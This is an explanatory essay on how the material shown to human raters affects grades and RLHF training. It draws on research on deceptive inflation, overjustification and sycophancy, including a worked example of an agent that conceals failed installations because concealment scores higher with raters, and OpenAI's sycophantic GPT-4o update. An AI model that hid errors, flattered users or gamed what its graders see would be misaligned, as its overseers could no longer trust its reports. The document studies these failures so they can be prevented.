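# What Human Raters Should Be Shown When Grading AI Outputs

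## How model outputs are graded and what raters can be shown

Companies first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so they add later stages of training. In one stage, people called raters grade the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they grade highly. Some raters are contract workers at data companies, and others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

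A judge model is an AI system that grades in a person's place. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his course on training methods that judge models have taken over much of the work since AI feedback became reliable enough to use. People still do some of it for the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as jobs for its paid workers.

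The designer of a grading task chooses the display, which is everything on the rater's screen besides the instructions. It includes the answer and may include the model's reasoning, a second answer, a source or a criticism. These choices can change the grades. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters different parts of the same AI fact-checker's output. Some parts improved the raters' judgment, while others misled them when the fact-checker was wrong.

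Three outcomes matter in choosing what to show raters. The first is how accurately they judge. The second is whether they notice sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or needed correction. The third is manipulability, or how far a model can raise its grade without improving its output.

### One grade, from the screen to the trained model

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease that began on 1 March and writes, "I want to move out in August. I only have to give a month's notice, right?" The model replies that one month's written notice is enough and cites clause 4. Clause 4 sets a general notice period of one month, but clause 11, several pages later, doubles it for anyone who leaves within the first year. The answer is wrong, but it sounds informed and agrees with what the tenant already believed.

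A rater can give one output an absolute rating, such as 4 out of 5, or make a pairwise comparison, which means choosing between two outputs. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are the common choice for training. A typical comparison scale has five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which leaves no middle option for a tie. With either scale, training often uses only which output the rater preferred and discards how strongly they preferred it.

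Say the rater compares the one-month answer with a vaguer one that advises the tenant to read the lease carefully, and she prefers the one-month answer. The developer stores the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is better only relative to the alternatives on the screen, and all of the answers may be wrong.

Many such records together train a reward model, a model that learns to predict raters' choices and then scores outputs during training. The usual method gives each answer a number r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the gap between the two numbers:

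P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In his notes to *Lecture 8* of the course, Lambert includes the interface and the framing of the comparison among the factors combined in this single score, along with helpfulness, honesty, tone and length. If a display made raters comfortable with confident citations, the reward model learns to score confident citations highly, but it doesn't separately record why raters preferred them.

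The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now also use methods that need no rater, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code. No such program exists for most questions like the tenant's, so people still grade many of the answers that are hard to check.

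One misjudged lease hardly matters in this process. Raters are already noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of them. Random errors tend to cancel out over many records, but when many raters err in the same direction because they all looked at the same kind of screen, the errors do not cancel out and the reward model learns them as a preference.

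### Grading for training and grading for evaluation

Grades can also be used for evaluation, where they inform a decision about a finished model, such as whether to release it or how to rank it against rivals. Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models, produces grades of this kind. An error in evaluation misleads developers about the model, while an error in training changes the model itself. The two uses overlap, however, because a company that builds twenty versions and releases the best-graded one has also selected for whatever pleases its raters.

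In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had used user feedback in both training and testing, and the update made the model markedly more sycophantic. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Before the release, OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version. The users seemed to like it, based on measures that included thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching a fault that thumbs-up clicks reward, because they relied partly on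 the same sort of click as the new training signal.

### What can go on the screen

The tenant's question can reach a rater in many forms. The wording in this table is invented, but the formats are real.

| Display | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | The question, and the reply that one month's notice is enough |
| Answer with reasoning trace | The reply, plus the intermediate text the model wrote before it: a search for the notice terms, a reading of clause 4, a calculation of dates |
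| Answer with reasoning summary | The reply, plus a shortened trace: "Checked the notice terms; clause 4 applies" |
| Answer with confidence score | The reply, plus "92% likely to be correct" |
| Two answers side by side | The reply, next to another that gives two months, or three |
| Answer with sources | The reply, plus the lease or passages from it |
| Answer with a critique | The reply, plus a second model's objection that clause 11 overrides clause 4 in the first year |
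| Answer with opposing arguments | The reply, plus a case for one month from clause 4 and a case for two months from clause 11 |

Developers can combine the kinds of material they show raters. An evidence-only display includes sources and quotations but leaves out the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. A two-sided explanation gives arguments both for and against the answer.

Each addition might help, but most can also mislead. A careful rater may notice that the reasoning trace omits clause 11, but only if she has the lease open and knows to look. Otherwise she sees several orderly steps toward a conclusion that already seemed plausible. A confidence score of 92% is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 92 of every 100 answers with that score are right, but the lease answer could still be one of the wrong ones. A second answer that gives two months alerts the rater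 to a disagreement worth checking. If it gives three months, neither of the answers she can choose is right.

It matters whether the added material is something the rater needs to check the answer, like the lease, or a model's commentary on the answer, like the reasoning, confidence score and critique. Without the lease, even an expert in tenancy law can only guess what this landlord and tenant agreed. The commentary may point to the right clause, but the rater still has to check whether it is correct. If an experiment adds the lease and the model's reasoning at the same time, the results cannot show which of them changed the grades.

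Real grading screens mix the two. On the labelling platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters see a search query, the candidate answers, retrieved reference notes and an analysis of the searcher's intent. They score each answer separately on criteria such as factual grounding and safety before comparing the answers side by side. The developers say they added the extra context to ground judgments in accurate information instead of intuition. The reference notes suit that purpose well, but the intent analysis suits it less well because the model in training wrote it, and raters could adopt the model's misreading of a query.

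The distinction is even less clear when the model selects the evidence. Suppose the model chooses an extract from the lease, and the rater sees that instead of the full text. If the extract quotes clause 4 word for word but omits clause 11, everything on the screen is authentic, yet the rater is worse informed than she thinks. So it matters who chose the evidence and whether the rater can look beyond it.

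### Measuring whether a display helps

All the measures need a reference label for each output, which is a trusted verdict on whether the output is right. These labels usually come from experts or from people with more time and information than the raters. Accuracy is the share of grades that match the labels. It combines the share of right outputs that raters accept with the share of wrong outputs they accept (the false acceptance rate), and these two rates are better kept separate.

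For example, suppose raters grade 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, once with the answer alone and once with some added commentary.

| | Answer alone | Answer with commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 6 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 84% |
| Acceptance of right answers | 75% | 95% |
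| False acceptance rate | 30% | 60% |

With the commentary, raters' accuracy rises by ten points, but their false acceptance rate doubles. The commentary makes raters more willing to accept any output, which improves accuracy when most outputs deserve acceptance. It also raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong, from 6 of 66 (9%) to 12 of 88 (14%).

Now keep the raters' behaviour the same and change the mix to 40 right outputs and 60 wrong ones. With the answer alone, raters accept 30 of the right outputs and reject 42 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 72%. With the commentary they accept 38 and reject 24, and accuracy falls to 62%. In general, if w is the share of wrong outputs, a is the rise in acceptance of right answers and f is the rise in the false acceptance rate, then

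change in accuracy = (1 − w) × a − w × f

Here a is 0.20 and f is 0.30, so the commentary helps when fewer than 40% of outputs are wrong and hurts when more are. The same display can therefore look good in one study and bad in another even if people respond to it the same way. This matters in practice because a developer may have judge models grade the easy cases and send raters the doubtful ones, where wrong outputs are more common.

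Two further measures concern trust in AI help. Over-reliance means doing worse with the help than without it on cases where the AI is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the help on cases where the AI is right. A rise in overall accuracy can hide both, as a Google DeepMind researcher explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, so the results need to be split by whether the AI was right. In the invented example, if the commentary defends every answer, the AI is wrong exactly when the output is wrong, and the drop from 14 correct rejections to 8 is over-reliance. A separate AI assistant can also be wrong when the output is right, because it may criticize a right answer and persuade the rater to reject it.

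Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance against a baseline of unassisted raters. They define under-reliance more broadly, counting every error raters make when the assistant's verdict is correct, including slips unrelated to distrust. They separate the two using only the assistant's final verdict, though they acknowledge that a wrong verdict can come with sound and useful evidence.

### Fixed outputs and outputs under optimisation

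The invented example uses a fixed set of 100 outputs. Many experiments on displays also use a fixed set, which researchers show to people in different ways to compare the grades. The model made the errors in such a set before anyone graded its outputs with the display being tested. In training, however, the outputs change in response to the grades.

Suppose that in a fixed set of answers about leases, those that cite a clause number are usually right, because the model tends to cite a clause only when it has found the relevant one. Raters who see and trust the citations will grade more accurately. But if the developer then trains the model on their grades, the model learns to always cite a clause, because doing so raises the score whether or not the clause is relevant. Citations no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and raters who still trust them accept more errors than before,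 even though the grading screen hasn't changed.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In RLHF, the reward model's score is a proxy for what people want. Lambert describes what typically happens when a model is trained too hard against it: the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the score improves on new prompts too, and the problem is what the score measures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, then tracked the gold score during optimisation against the second model.

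The risk that a model will learn to exploit what raters are shown depends partly on which parts of it training can change. If grades reward the answer and the reasoning trace together, the model can learn to write traces that persuade raters. A critique from a separate model that stays unchanged is harder to exploit, though answers can still drift toward errors the critic tends to miss. Training can't change a source document such as a lease, but it can change which extract raters see if the model chooses it.

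To detect manipulation, researchers have to compare the gain in grades with the gain in real quality, measured by a check that was not used in training. Raters' accuracy alone may not reveal it. Suppose that, in the first mix of 80 right and 20 wrong outputs, training makes wrong answers so convincing that raters with the commentary accept 95% of them, the same rate as for right ones. They would then accept 76 right outputs and reject one wrong output, for an accuracy of 77%. That is still above the 74% they reached with the answer alone, although their grades would no longer help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

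## What theory predicts when a rater sees only part of the picture

A rater who sees only the reply about the lease has to guess what the model did to produce it. She may assume that it read the whole document or suspect that it stopped at clause 4, and her grade depends on which she believes. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that when grades rest on guesses like these, RLHF favours whatever looks best to the rater, which can differ from what she would want if she saw everything.

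### What happened and what the rater saw

Lang and colleagues describe a task as a sequence of states. A state is everything that is true at one moment, including the files on a computer and the result of the last command. The model sees the states and follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action. A full sequence of states is called a history, written h. Its return, G(h), is how good the history really is by the rater's own standards.

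The rater sees observations instead of states. The observation kernel gives the probability of each observation in each state. In the main results the kernel is deterministic, so a given state always produces the same observation, but different states can produce identical observations. Displays work the same way. If a display shows only the answer, the rater can't distinguish a model that read the whole lease from one that never opened it when both write the same reply.

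From the observations O(h), the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each history h′ that might lie behind them. How good the output looks to her is the average return over those possibilities:

G_obs(h) = sum over all h′ of B(h′ | O(h)) × G(h′)

The rater's choices between outputs follow the same kind of curve as in the reward-model formula, with G_obs in place of the score r. Standard RLHF treats those choices as judgments of what really happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs, give or take a constant. Training then maximises the average G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the average true return, J, which the developer wanted. These two averages can differ widely when the grader has no access to the source, as in the training run described in "What models learn when they are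 trained on what raters see", where the reward model was not given the story.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can overestimate or underestimate an output. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately and average each over all of a policy's outputs. They then define two faults, both relative to a reference policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the reference policy, it looks better to the rater (higher J_obs) and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but actually performs worse (lower J). The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work, when a fifteen-minute account would have left time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the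 model to intend anything.

Suppose one policy maximises J_obs but not J, and a second maximises J but not J_obs. The central theorem is that, with deterministic observations, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The first policy, which RLHF favours, has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its J_obs − J is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, its underestimation lower, or both.

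The theorem allows the rater's beliefs to be any probabilities, sensible or not, as long as they depend on what she observes and not on the policy in training. If she knew the exact policy and updated her beliefs perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because her overestimates of some outputs would balance her underestimates of others. But no real rater knows how often the model hides its failures. The theorem also assumes that raters choose by expected return, with some randomness. Lang and colleagues admit that this is false of real people and consider it optimistic.

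Another simplification, which matters more for chatbots, is that observations in the model depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the AI's actions. This leaves out an AI that reports on its own work, such as an investment manager that tells a client it has made gains when it hasn't. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers a related case where an assistant takes an action that leaves the human less informed than another available action would.

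### A failed installation

In the main example of Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a package that needs those drivers) with normal logging, or try to install it with an extra instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation fails and the agent has discarded the error, the log the rater sees shows only the driver installation, as it would if the agent had stopped there.

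In their example, a successful installation is worth 11, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, and a failure that appears in the log is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth slightly less, say −5, because the user dislikes the concealment. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. She then values the short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 she gives an honest error message.

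| Policy | True average (J) | Average as it looks to the rater (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, even though honest logging is better for the user. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result as a condition on the evaluation error, J_obs − J. A worse policy can win only if its extra evaluation error is at least as large as its loss in true value. In this example, hiding errors loses 0.5 points of true value and adds 1.5 points of evaluation error.

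With these values, hiding scores higher until the rater's suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues tested this threshold by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices, and the learned policy switched where the formula predicted.

### One more observation

Suppose the log also recorded whether each command had succeeded. The rater could then distinguish a hidden failure from an early stop, which had looked the same, and would value the failure at −5. Hiding would average 3.0 against 3.5 for honest logging, so the incentive to hide would disappear, even if the log didn't explain what went wrong.

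Warning raters about hidden errors can also make honest logging win, if it raises their suspicion above 83%, but it doesn't produce the best policy when attempts rarely succeed. If only 10% succeed, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a value of 1, because an honest attempt averages −2.5. A rater with 90% suspicion would value the short log at −4.4, so the agent earns more by attempting the installation in full view, which is overjustification. With a less suspicious rater, the agent earns most by attempting the installation and hiding the failure. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion makes the best policy win when an attempt can succeed but does so less than a third of the time. The extra line in the log would solve this, because the rater could then see that the agent had stopped and would give it the full value of 1.

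An added observation can also leave a different pair of histories looking the same. In a second example from the same paper, an agent installs the programming language Python and then may install NumPy, a package for it. The log always shows a failed NumPy installation but by default shows nothing for a successful one. The agent can no longer hide a failure, but no message could mean either that it succeeded or that it never tried. Relative to not trying, success is worth 5 and failure −1, so with even odds of success, an attempt is worth 2 on average. A rater who is 90% sure that no message means success gives 4.5 to doing nothing and an average of 1.75 to trying, so the agent learns not to try. If she is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print long success messages that she doesn't want to read. Similarly, a screen that flags wrong citations but not missing ones could reward a model for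 citing nothing.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

Lang and colleagues also consider keeping the display the same and changing how the developer interprets the grades. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment on a simulated robot hand. People watching a video gave good grades when the hand was only in front of a ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it. A developer who knew the raters believed this could interpret those grades as approval of grasping, and train the hand to grasp.

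Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to work out what the rater values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The grades therefore determine only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A learning system could assign a very high value to success with error messages off and a correspondingly low value to success with them on, and still match every choice the rater made. It would then train the agent to switch off error messages.

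Lang and colleagues call the leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the return function that some reward over states could produce and that average to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every observation. If the only such change is zero, the grades determine the return function up to a constant, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result. Otherwise, the correction can make the learner's choice worse. Suppose options A and B look identical to the rater and are each worth 1, while C is worth 2. Ordinary RLHF values A and B correctly and picks C. If the rater thinks A and B are equally likely, a corrected learner could value A at 9 and B at −7, which fits her choices just as well, and pick A.

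The correction led to the best policy in three of four simulated settings, while ordinary RLHF did so in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, since their theory had predicted leftover ambiguity in that setting.

The correction also needs a description of the rater's beliefs, but nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré replace histories with features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and describe a belief by how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present. The ambiguity vanishes if her beliefs across all the observations vary enough to span the combinations of features that can occur. If she always credits "cites a clause" and "cites the right clause" to the same degree, developers can infer only their combined value from her grades. Developers wouldn't need to know her exact features. They could use a broader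 model if it could represent every set of values and grades that her true beliefs allow and still left no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They have a second AI, the monitor, read the agent's full record and write a critique of any deception. A third AI verifies the critique before the agent loses reward. They prove that deception no longer benefits the agent if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds the extra evaluation error. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its expected score is always off by less than half of what it awards for a correct finding and the penalties remain large enough. In the CUDA table, hiding scores one point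 higher and half of attempts fail, so a penalty of more than two points for each exposed failure would remove the advantage. In tests on small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It depends on the monitor seeing the full record, so it supplies the missing observation rather than correcting for its absence.

Some of what a rater needs to know hasn't happened yet when she grades. *RLHS* (2025) has people grade after seeing a simulated outcome, which for the tenant might be a demand for a second month's rent. The paper treats people's mispredictions of how advice will turn out as a separate problem from the hidden states that Lang and colleagues study.

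### Whether the rater checks

All of this assumes that the rater takes in what she is shown. A forty-page lease on the screen can't inform her rating if she doesn't read it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer, so checking the answer with the explanation must take less effort than doing the task from scratch. Their example is a maze, where finding a path takes a long search but checking one that someone has drawn takes seconds. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive shows the reader something about the AI, but she still has to judge the review herself.

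Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five tasks where it could be checked, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern supports the theory but doesn't test it, because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the studies were done and only five allowed checking.

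Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using five online experiments with 731 participants. They treat checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against reward. Participants picked the true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, with 340 people, drawing the AI's path on the maze reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. In the second, people accepted more wrong suggestions when the path was given as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was drawn, although both contained the same information. In another, with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for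 each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models workers who use AI and reaches a similar conclusion about incentives. Rewarding workers for checking the AI's output makes delegating without checking less attractive, though the benefit varies with the worker's ability.

A simple version of the trade-off is that checking pays when

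chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × value of finding it > cost of the check

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, a check finds 90% of errors, and finding an error is worth a dollar to the rater. The expected gain from checking is 18 cents. She will skip the check if she has to read the whole lease, which takes 50 cents' worth of her time, but she will make it if a critique points her to clause 11 and checking takes only 5 cents' worth.

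### Predictions for each display

These theories predict the direction of an effect but not its size. In the CUDA example, the prediction depends on whether the rater's suspicion is above or below 83%, and we can't work out from the mathematics where a real rater's suspicion falls or whether she holds anything like a probability. The effort a check takes and the value she puts on finding an error would also have to be measured. Within those limits, the theories make the following predictions about the displays in the first section.

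| Display | Raters should judge better when | Training on the grades could reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | They can check the answer from their own knowledge | Answers that sound right, including those that agree with the user |
| Reasoning trace | A wrong step is easier to spot than a wrong answer | Traces without visible faults, if the grades cover the trace |
| Reasoning summary | It keeps the step where the error lies | Leaving out doubtful steps |
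| Confidence score | Low scores direct their checking to likely errors | High stated confidence, whether or not it is justified |
| Two answers side by side | The answers differ on a point they can check | Beating the other answer on whatever is easiest to see |
| Sources | A short passage settles the question | Selective quotation, if the model chooses the passage |
| Critique | It names a specific fault they can confirm | Errors that the critic misses |
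| Opposing arguments | One side points to a decisive, checkable fact | Persuasive arguments, if the grades also train the arguers |

Sycophancy is hardest to notice when the rater sees only the answer. If she shares the tenant's belief about notice periods, a model that checked the lease and a model that just agreed with him can look equally good to her. She can tell them apart if she also sees the passage from clause 11 of the lease.

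A confidence score can make raters check less. If a rater trusts a score of 92%, she puts the chance of an error at 8%, and the expected gain from checking falls from 18 cents to about 7. A check that costs 10 cents is then no longer worth making. Skipping it saves effort if the scores are accurate. But if a model learns to give high scores to its wrong answers, raters who trust those scores will skip the checks that would expose the errors.

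Fok and Weld describe a thought experiment that applies to side-by-side displays, in which a person must decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They conjecture that seeing a path to the AI's chosen exit would barely help, because another exit might be closer, whereas seeing the shortest paths to all three would settle the question. By the same reasoning, showing two answers should help most when each comes with the material needed to check it. Seeing options together may also change which qualities people weigh, as discussed in "Experiments comparing single ratings with side-by-side choices".

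Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can use it to check the answer. A reasoning trace that faithfully reports how the model reached its answer can still contain a plausible mistake that nobody notices, while an argument the model made up afterwards can lead the rater to the right clause. In the maze experiments, every wrong path went through a wall, so anyone who looked closely could find the fault. Training on grades that cover the trace could make such faults harder to find.

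## Experiments comparing single ratings with side-by-side choices

A rater who sees one answer has to judge it against a standard she already has in mind. If she sees two, she also judges each against the other. Psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation. Long before chatbots, they found that people can prefer one option when they see each alone and the other when they see both.

### Why the two formats can disagree

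Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written more KY programs and the other had better university grades. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, but all of them named a salary they would pay. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

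| | KY programs written | Grade average (out of 5) | Offer when seen together | Offer when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced candidate | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Candidate with high grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee argues this happened because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but few could tell whether ten KY programs was a lot. Students who saw one candidate therefore relied on the grades. Those who saw both could tell that one had seven times the other's experience, so they gave experience more weight.

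Telling people the range of available quality can supply the missing standard without a second option. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion percentage, which meant little to most people. Students who saw one player offered more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212), while students who saw both offered more for the better-sounding one ($228 against $204). Hsee then told other students the best and worst distortion figures on the market. Those who saw a single player now also offered more for the better sound ($222 against $177), and the reversal disappeared. A rating scale with examples of a poor and an excellent answer might help a rater in the same way.

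People who evaluate options separately can even favour one that is clearly worse. Students who saw only one set of dinnerware offered more for 24 intact pieces than for a 40-piece set that contained the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. Hsee and colleagues also discuss studies in which students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers with little content than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. The psychologist Herbert Marsh predicted that students would notice the difference in content if they compared the lectures.

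But joint evaluation can exaggerate differences that hardly matter later. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who compares two loudspeaker models and buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home she has nothing to compare it with, so she no longer notices the better sound, but she sees the ugly cabinets every day. A chatbot user, too, usually sees only one answer. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that experiments of this kind don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

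This could affect how a rater grades answers to the tenant's question from the first section. She can tell from one answer whether it is fluent and confident, but she will find it harder to tell whether it covers enough of the lease. If it leaves out clause 11, a second answer that mentions the clause would show her the omission. Comparing the answers won't help if both leave it out.

### Ratings and rankings of the same chatbot answers

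Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early large test of the two formats on language models. They had Alpaca-7B, a small model, answer thousands of instructions, then collected grades for 500 pairs of its answers. Thirteen crowd workers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers graded each item, and the main analysis combined the grades of three. They converted the separate scores into rankings, so that an answer scored 5 ranked above one scored 4, and two answers scored 5 tied.

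The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. Most of those disagreements involved a tie:

| Result of the two formats | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Different people used the two formats, so some of the disagreement comes from the people rather than the formats. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's side-by-side choice matched the majority of three others. Counting half a point when only one side called a tie, the match was 62.7%. Scoring the table by the same rule gives 63.1%, so the two formats agreed about as well as people using side-by-side choices did. The comparison is rough because each result in the table pools three people's judgments, which should make it steadier. Even so, the headline figure overstates how much the format alone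 changes.

GPT-3.5 graded in both formats, so differences between human raters can't explain its inconsistencies. Its scores and choices disagreed on 58% of 42,000 comparisons, but it picked opposite winners in only about 9%. The other disagreements involved a tie in one format. Some ties occurred because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed.

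Workers' explanations suggest one reason for the reversals. In one task, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. One attempt was plain, and the other was a rambling story about two people peeling an orange. Neither contained a blank. Workers who scored the attempts separately checked them against the rules, giving the plain one a 4 and the story a 2. Two of the three workers who compared them side by side preferred the story, and one called the plain version "kind of boring in comparison".

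This example changes two things at once, what the workers saw and what kind of question they answered. In a follow-up, Bansal and colleagues kept the 1-to-7 scale but collected scores for two answers shown together. The rankings from these scores disagreed with those from separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. That suggests the second answer on the screen matters even when the scale stays the same. The evidence would be stronger if they had also repeated the separate scoring, to show how often two rounds in the same format disagree. They also don't specify whether people or a model gave the new scores.

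The format can also change which model appears to have improved most. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then graded the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much the win rate against DaVinci-003 rose when the picks replaced ordinary Alpaca answers.

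| How people graded the result | Trained on scores | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Separate scores | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The model trained on choices clearly beat the model trained on scores when evaluators compared outputs side by side, but the two were almost level when evaluators scored each output separately. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. It persisted when the researchers converted the training scores into rankings and trained both reward models by the same method, so a difference in training method doesn't explain it. A developer who trains and tests a model with comparisons may therefore be partly measuring how well it has learned to win comparisons.

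### Distracting wording and forced choices

A rater who must choose between two equally good answers has to decide on something other than quality. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant wording then decides the result. The researchers used four open-weight judge models and existing pairs of chatbot answers. They recorded which answer a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate, or more polite and accommodating. They told this model to preserve the factual content, including any mistakes.

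Across the three kinds of rewriting, the judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairs when they compared answers, and in about 9% when they scored them separately. The polite version, which Tripathi and colleagues call sycophantic, changed only the tone. It didn't endorse a user's false belief, so this experiment didn't test whether judges would notice that kind of sycophancy.

Separate scores might look robust only because they are coarse, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would never be distracted. When all the answers followed their formatting instructions, the judges gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Another test rules out this explanation, at least for clear faults. The researchers paired an answer that followed three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or all of them. The judges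 usually identified the better answer with either method. When the worse answer was made more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scores barely changed.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and score every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's choices on a pair went against its own majority choice, and for 28% of the pairs the figure was above 20%. In many of the unstable pairs, the two answers had almost the same average score. Across all the pairs, the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale.

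Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so ordinary comparisons should be more consistent. The separate scores were also noisy. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, several times the typical gap between the answers, so scoring once can't settle a close case any better than comparing once. The advantage of scoring is that it can show a tie, such as two scores of 9, whereas a forced choice always seems to show that one answer is better.

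The percentages from these experiments don't apply to people. Human raters in the Bansal study called 31% of pairs equal, far more often than Tripathi's judges did, even though the raters had on-screen instructions to use that option sparingly. The repeated comparisons in the first section showed that people are inconsistent too, but those comparisons used different pairs from Yagubyan's.

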